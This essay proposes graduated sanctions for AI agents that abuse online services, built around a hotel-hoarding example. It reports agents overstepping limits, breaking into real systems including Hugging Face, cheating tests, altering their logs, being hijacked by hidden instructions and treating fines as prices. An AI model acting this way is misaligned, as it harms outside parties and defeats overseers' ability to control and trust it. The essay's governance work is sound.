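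The rest of the evidence may not last. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. If the site waits two months to tell the travel company about the reservations, the company may no longer be able to find out why its agent made them.

### Counts and rates

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider the proportion of abuse as well as the amount. A count alone can single out the wrong agent. Suppose one agent makes 500 abusive requests out of 1,000,000, and another makes 100 out of 200. The first has made five times as many, but they are only 0.05% of its requests, compared with 50% for the second. A service that banned every agent with more than 200 abusive requests would ban the first and miss the second.

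However, an operator can manipulate a rate. The second agent could lower its rate to 0.05% by sending 199,800 harmless searches, which would take about five and a half hours at ten a second. The site can prevent this by calculating abusive reservations as a share of all reservations, not all requests.

Serious harm can still justify a restriction when the rate is low, as with the photographer's agent. If each of the first agent's 500 requests kept a family out of a hotel, they would justify restricting it even at a rate of 0.05%.

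### When most of the flagged agents are innocent

A service with thousands of agents will probably use software to find the abusive ones, and even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent agents. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 agents are abusive, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 abusive agents and 198 innocent ones, so 69% of the flagged agents are innocent. Even with a low error rate, the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because the site has 99 innocent agents for every abusive one.

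Anthropic also had to search many records for a few serious cases in 2026, when it looked for times its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts of what its models had written and done, and flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious.

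A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, and it doesn't belong in the record until someone has checked it. For example, Microsoft's risk ratings depend partly on whether an agent has contacted unfamiliar resources. A travel company's agent would also trigger that signal if the company had just started selling trips to Japan.

The site could also wait for three flags before acting. If the flags are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, the chance that an abusive agent gets all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For an innocent agent it is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. The site would then miss 27 abusive agents instead of 10, but it would hardly ever restrict an innocent one.

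| | Abusive agents restricted | Innocent agents restricted | Innocent share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One flag | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| Three independent flags | 73 | Almost none (0.08 on average) | 0.1% |
| Three flags, with all false flags caused by one bug | 73 | 198 | 73% |

### Forty copies of one failure

The last row of the table shows what happens if the false flags share a cause. Suppose the confirmation page often times out after the site accepts a reservation. Some agents try again, and the detector counts the duplicates as hoarding. It flags the same 198 innocent agents on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Waiting for three flags spares none of them, and because it also lets some abusive agents go, innocent agents make up a larger share of those restricted.

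Using several AI models as detectors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

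Kohli used a standard formula to convert a number of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same errors. In the main test r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, three flags would be worth about 1.7 independent flags, and forty would be worth about 2.5. Flags on misbehaving agents may be more or less correlated than answers about sentences, so these figures are only a rough guide.

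Choosing better or more varied detectors may not prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges were even more likely to share errors, including judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between two different kinds of automated judge.

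A service also can't discover a shared error by checking whether its detectors agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research showing that an error common to every judge remains after averaging and can't be detected from their scores. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples. The booking site could have people examine 30 of the 288 flagged agents. The reviewers should expect about 20 to be innocent, and if most of those 20 had encountered the same time-out, they would have found the bug.

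The site should therefore record 40 copies of one failure as one entry with 40 repeats. More repeats still do more harm, since 40 blocks of rooms keep out more guests than one, so the site may need to stop the agent at once. Repeats after a warning are also new evidence, because they show that the operator knew about the problem and did not fix it.

The Anthropic break-ins show why the grouping matters. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same test, so there were seven runs in all. The same outside partner built every test. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. This could be counted as seven offences by run, four by incident, or one by shared cause. The shared mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because the models behaved differently. One stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real,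 while another recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway.

### What can replace motive?

For agents, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) suggests a more practical test than motive, which American courts often weigh in litigants. Under this test, responsibility depends on how much each party contributed to the harm and what it knew, or should reasonably have known, beforehand. An operator can't escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety checks. In the hotel example, the email of 29 October is the best evidence of what the travel company knew.

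The cause still affects what should happen next. The 212 reservations could have come from a software fault, an order from the company or the agent's own pursuit of cheap rooms. Someone could also have hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in a web page it read, perhaps to make rival hotels look full.

An agent doesn't need a mind to pursue a task in this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that words such as "plan" can describe a pattern of behaviour without implying human-like intent.

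*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostile intent. Johnson tested other parts of the design in a simulation, but not its sanctions. The rule could mistake a malfunctioning agent for a hostile one, because a bug that makes an agent repeat every reservation produces systematic errors. A better sign of malfunction would be that agents from unrelated operators repeat reservations on the same page and stop when the site repairs it.

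A hijacked agent typically works normally until it reads an attacker's hidden instructions, then starts following them. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 artificial agent runs, with every step labelled, for building detectors of this change. A simple detector caught 55.4% of the attacks. It caught 88% of those in which the attacker kept control to the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent soon returned to its original task. It also flagged agents that had refused hidden instructions nearly twice as often as agents that had never encountered any, so a service that relied on it could restrict an agent for resisting an attack.

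*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing an agent's action back to the text that caused it, using the model's attention weights, which are numbers that indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The method then checks whether whoever supplied that text had the authority to give such an instruction. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If those rates applied to 10,000 agents, 100 of them hijacked, it would flag 93 of the hijacked agents and 663 of the others. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the booking site doesn't have.

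A company's instructions to its agent would largely settle whether the company ordered the abuse, but the company holds them and could alter them before handing them over. It may also not know who gave the order. Microsoft warns that if people can use an agent without signing in, audit records can't tie their requests to a particular person. The operator's response to a warning may reveal more. The Wikipedian found evidence that TomWikiAssist's operator changed the agent's code after an editor had stopped it, which is hard to explain as a malfunction.

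Even the company that built a model can find it difficult to establish whether an agent's conduct came from its own pursuit of its task. In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

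The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but the model had clearly said so at the time in only about 1% of cases. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but continued at much the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

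In other replays, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A service should therefore record when it gave each warning and who received it. If only the agent saw the warning, its later conduct is weak evidence of what the operator knew.

### How reliably can anyone find the cause?

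An agent's written reasoning is often the most useful evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that agents often reveal their intent there before acting on it. But Anthropic's first assessment went wrong partly because it relied on what the models had written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that some agents had altered their logs, so an agent's log is not proof of what it did.

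Automated diagnosis is not yet reliable enough to decide a case. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could name the source of the problem in 497 unsafe runs. The models chose from eight answers, which covered the user's input, the environment, external sources such as tools, and the agent's own logic. GPT-5.4 was right 33.6% of the time, and the best specialised model 46.8%. The runs were synthetic, and stronger general models have appeared since.

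The service often sees only the last step in a long chain. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the main cause of an action, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, from the later steps that carried it forward. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,140 failed runs, in which the earliest decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. The best method in the paper found that exact step 24.1% of the time, and two people examining the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

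The booking site therefore shouldn't have to prove the cause before it stops the reservations. It should have to prove what the agent did, what harm followed and what warning the site gave. The company can supply evidence of the cause, since it has better access to the agent's instructions and reasoning. If the company shows that someone hijacked its agent, the site should restore access once the company fixes the weakness. An individual using a ready-made assistant may have no logs to offer, so the site should ask the assistant's provider for them before drawing conclusions from their absence.

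### Should the operator see the evidence?

Like Google, the booking site has reason to withhold evidence that could help an abuser avoid detection. If the site tells the travel company that it noticed 212 reservations under one name, the next batch may have 212 different names.

Secrecy can also hide faults in the site itself. In the illustration, 198 of the 288 flagged agents are innocent, and their operators may be the first to notice that the site's confirmation page keeps timing out. They can't report this if they don't know which requests caused the trouble.

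The site can disclose what the agent did without explaining how it detected this, as Google could have done. The company can already look up its own reservations, so listing them reveals little. This works less well with a long record, because someone who sees 30 entries, all with more than 50 reservations an hour, can guess the detector's threshold. Evidence of harm may also identify the person who complained.

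Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller logs for investigators. If an operator disputes a service's restriction, an independent reviewer could examine the fuller logs and tell the operator whether they support it.

OpenAI allowed a review of this kind after about 700 of its agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated publicly whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Their access let them investigate motive as well as conduct, and they found that many of the agents had accidentally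 received impossible tasks. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

The operator can't see the evidence, so it still has to trust a reviewer's reading of it, and the reviewer depends on the service to hand over the right files. Reviews can also be slow. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

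That would be excessive for a dispute over 212 hotel rooms. For ordinary cases, a reviewer could instead examine a random sample of the site's restrictions every few months and check how the detector works. This could also uncover a bug affecting several operators, which individual appeals would miss because each operator sees only its own entries.

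## What would a graduated scheme for agents look like, and would it change their behaviour?

Once the booking site has a checked record of what the travel company's agent did, it has to choose a restriction. A graduated scheme starts with a mild measure and moves to a harsher one only if the abuse continues after notice. The table shows one possible scheme with suggested time limits. A service where agents can do more damage would want shorter steps.

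| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Duration | Who decides | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning to agent and operator | A first clear breach | One checked entry in the record | Counts for six months | A staff member | The operator can dispute the entry in writing |
| Throttling | The same breach after a warning | Two entries, and proof that the warning arrived | 14 days | Software, following a published rule | A staff member, within two days |
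| Loss of the abused permission | The breach continues at the slower rate | Entries that all concern that function | 14 days | A staff member | A colleague who played no part in the decision |
| Approval of each such request | The 14 days end without a shown repair | The same entries | 60 days | A staff member, within two hours of each request | A colleague who played no part in the decision |
| Suspension | The abuse moves to another function or agent | Entries linking the new abuse to the old | 30 days | A manager | A manager from another team |
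| Revocation | The abuse resumes after a suspension | The full record and the operator's replies | One year, then a new application | Two managers | A reviewer outside the service |
| Restoration | The end date arrives, or the operator shows a repair | Test results, for an early return | First month at the throttled rate | Automatic at the end date; a staff member for an early return | The same as for the restriction itself |

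*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three ways to escalate a sanction on AI agents: a bigger penalty, a tighter restriction or a longer exclusion. This scheme uses tighter restrictions and longer exclusions, because a service that holds no deposit has nothing to deduct a fine from.

### Three months with the travel company's agent

The site sends its first warning on 29 October, after the agent has held about 90 rooms under the name "A. Guest". It emails the company a list of the reservations and puts a short notice in its reply to the agent's next request. The company needs the warning because it controls the agent's instructions. The agent may also correct itself if the notice arrives at the right moment. When Anthropic replayed its break-ins, a reminder worked far more often when it was the last thing the model read.

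If the company replies that the agent is faulty, the site could follow Johnson's design and quarantine the agent without moving it up the ladder of sanctions. The quarantine has a time limit, so an operator can't keep promising a repair indefinitely.

The company doesn't reply, and on 3 November the agent holds another 212 rooms. The site discovers this when the agent cancels them nine days later, and limits the agent to ten free reservations a day. At that rate, holding 212 rooms would take 22 days. Software can impose this limit by itself because a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. If the company shows that the warning went to an employee who had left, the site should lift the limit and send the warning again.

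The agent keeps holding ten rooms a day under the same name. After a week, a staff member switches off its free reservations for 14 days. The agent can still search for rooms and pay for them outright, and the company's other 39 agents are unaffected.

The company sometimes has good reason to hold rooms, for example when a school is still counting the pupils on a trip. The agent can therefore make free reservations again after the 14 days, but a member of the site's staff has to approve each one. This step is the closest to a pre-filing order. It is milder than switching the function off, but it comes later because it takes up staff time. The 14 days first give the company a chance to fix the agent without using the site's staff time.

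Three weeks later, another of the company's agents starts holding rooms at the same hotels under invented names. A manager suspends both agents for 30 days. The site checks keys on every request, so both agents stop immediately.

A week after the suspension ends, both agents go back to hoarding. The site revokes their keys and won't issue the company new ones for any agent that reserves rooms, though the company's employees can still book on the website.

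A decision this serious needs an outside reviewer. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated ten agents divided among three organisations and programmed the organisation that ran the platform to cheat. It made 55 false reports, judged them against a log that it controlled, and sanctioned an innocent agent every time. When the other organisations could check a shared record, all 55 reports failed. The researchers built the simulation to produce this result, but it still illustrates why an appeal is worth little if the accuser keeps the only log.

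Every restriction short of revocation ends on its set date without the company having to apply. The company can also end one early by showing that it has fixed the problem. Suppose the company finds that it had told its agents to hold rooms until prices fell, and deletes the instruction. The site shouldn't rely on the deletion alone, because an agent asked to find cheap rooms might adopt the same tactic without being told to. The site could run the agent on a test copy of itself where prices are falling. If the agent hoards no rooms in 200 trials, the site can be about 95% confident that the agent would hoard rooms in fewer than 1.5% of similar cases.

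### Pausing first and checking afterwards

The travel company took about three months to reach revocation. That delay may be tolerable when the harm is empty hotel rooms, but an agent deleting customers' files could finish in minutes.

For serious or irreversible harm, the site therefore needs a separate emergency measure that lets software or the person on duty pause the agent after a single act. A person then reviews the pause within an hour and tells the operator what happened. The pause lapses after 24 hours unless someone who has read the operator's reply extends it and gives reasons. Without that deadline, a pause could become a permanent ban because nobody looked at it. Alberta's interim orders follow a similar sequence, though over weeks.

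A short pause needs much less evidence than a long suspension. If a restriction costs an innocent operator c, and prevents damage d when the attack is real, it does more good than harm when

chance that the attack is real > c ÷ (c + d)

Suppose an hour's pause would cost an innocent operator $300 in lost business and prevent $30,000 of damage in a real attack. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If a month's suspension would cost an innocent operator $20,000 and prevent the same damage, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%.

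In Johnson's design, when someone makes an urgent report about illegal content or leaked personal data, a reviewer can hide the item first and arrange a full review afterwards. People may abuse an emergency measure like this, for example by reporting a rival's agent on the busiest day of the year. To discourage such abuse, an agent whose urgent report proves unfounded loses more reputation than it would for an ordinary complaint.

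### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were meant to work alone, without internet access. Instead they got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

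Restoring access before anyone has shown a repair can let the abuse resume. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in a shared system. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed the damage without dealing with its cause. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

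The intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the attack, closed the weaknesses, revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and informed law enforcement. The company still didn't know whose agents had carried out the attack.

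OpenAI didn't know either that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to the break-in the next day. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July and credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its systems. But Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven the attack and restricted access to it. It also delayed its most advanced training runs.

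Graduated sanctions would not have helped Hugging Face, because there was no earlier offence to count and no known operator to warn. One intrusion justified cutting off every credential involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on how much governance the agents share. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could stop them altogether once it found out what they were doing.

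OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the emergency pause. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain. Half an hour would have been quick enough in July, if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

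Automatic blocks also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. A service that blocks automatically should have a person on call, including at weekends, who can lift mistaken blocks.

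The courts moved much more slowly. On 16 November, four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI over the incident and other alleged attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal system answers questions about agents slowly and in retrospect, if at all. A lawsuit may decide who is responsible, but it comes too late to limit the damage.

### Do penalties change what agents do?

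Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between sessions. If a service bans such an agent on Monday, the agent may start work on Tuesday without knowing about the ban. The sanction then can't deter it the way a fine may deter a person. The sanction can still contain the agent, since throttling slows the abuse and removing a permission prevents it, whatever the agent remembers. The sanction also alerts the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. Johnson would let agents and operators look up their current status, and holds them responsible for doing so.

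This reasoning is persuasive, but Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never exercised the sanctions, so it provides no evidence that they work.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did test sanctions. Their ten agents, all running on a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, intimidate each other and set fire to buildings. In the most relevant of their studies, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent offended again, typically within an hour of game time. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended, when the offender had little time to reoffend.

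One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of those sanctions. It had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. Agents could also expect to gain points from crime. An act of intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report lost 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points, so an agent that calculated perfectly would have carried on too. The study is therefore good evidence that a penalty may not override an agent's instructions, but weaker evidence that agents ignore penalties in general.

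The other nine agents may have responded to more certain proof. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record guaranteed it. The researchers had also told the agents how likely proof was, so the difference could come from the record, the announcement or chance.

Refusing the crimes outright worked much better. In eight runs where the system blocked every criminal action, it refused 124 attempts and no crime took place, which follows from the design. In another run, agents that reached their limit on intimidation turned to punching, so a service that removes one permission should watch for the same abuse in another form. Two of the three researchers had designed the protocol they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their data.

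Other experiments also found little deterrence. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. When players could punish each other, human contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while those of AI agents fell by 0.25 to 2.32. At least among models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the agents tended to punish the players who gave most, so the punishment was unlikely to encourage anyone to give more.

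In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed by choosing content to post. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. Removal may not have caused the difference, because the agents that lost posts were probably the ones that already favoured harmful content. But it clearly didn't stop them from choosing harmful content, and nine of the ten agents would have scored higher without those choices.

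The wording of a penalty can matter as much as its size. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them that the law required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt gave the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100%. Five of the other models always complied, whether the prompt mentioned no penalty or the small fine.

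The models seem to have differed in whether they treated the small fine as a price. A warning should therefore state plainly that the agent may not hold rooms without a named traveller, and shouldn't present the sanction as something to weigh against the benefits. Mentioning penalties against others can also help. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned a fine at another company. However, these models were responding to words in a prompt and had not been penalised themselves.

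Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite two experiments with more encouraging results. In one, harsher punishments lowered simulated crime. In the other, punishment helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that let agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents running on reasoning models preferred the other group and exploited it. If operators chose services the same way, some abusive agents would move from strict services to lenient ones.

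None of these experiments tested whether a warning leads the operator to change the agent, which is what a graduated scheme depends on most. The cases so far are mixed. MJ Rathbun's operator barely reacted to the attack on the Matplotlib volunteer, and TomWikiAssist's operator appears to have changed the code to get around a block. But a willing operator can greatly change how an agent behaves. When OpenAI repeated its test with the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, a far larger effect than any penalty had in these experiments.

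### Instant bans or graduated steps?

The simplest alternative is to ban an agent at its first breach. The rule is clear, software can apply it, and nobody has to track which step each agent has reached. If the agent doesn't learn from sanctions, every milder step gives it another chance to do harm, and the travel company's agents got several such chances.

An instant ban makes every false accusation very damaging. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competition between chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents followed the rules, and the researchers had trained or instructed the other half to misbehave. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report removed an agent for good. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others, because bad agents filed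 false reports against their competitors. The rule worked better in the fishery, where the agents trained to misbehave mostly reported accurately.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried judging each agent on its reliability over time, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best version made half as many wrongful removals as the instant ban at the same rate of correct removals, though no version was best in every setting. The advantage would be smaller for a service that can check each report in its own logs. But the booking site relies partly on reports from hotels, and a hotel might want to get rid of an agent that sends guests to its rivals.

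The earlier example of the flawed detector allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. It flagged 90 abusive agents and 198 innocent ones. An instant ban would hit all 198 innocent agents. Suppose the site warns everyone first, and 90% of the innocent operators clear up the mistake. That prevents about 178 wrongful bans but gives the 90 abusers one more chance. The warning is better unless giving an abuser that chance does more than about twice as much harm as a wrongful ban. With a more accurate detector, the case for an instant ban would be stronger.

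With graduated steps, a service can also tell honest operators what to fix. The Google subscriber who lost access twice had to guess. A dishonest operator banned without reasons may learn only to open another account.

The booking site doesn't have to treat everyone alike. It could immediately revoke an hour-old account that does nothing but hoard rooms and has no identifiable operator, as long as a person answers appeals. An established operator should normally get the full sequence. But refusing the abused request worked most reliably in the experiments, so whenever the breach is obvious, the site could take that step early and switch off free reservations with the first warning. The travel company's agent would then have lost free reservations on 29 October, five days before it held the 212 rooms.
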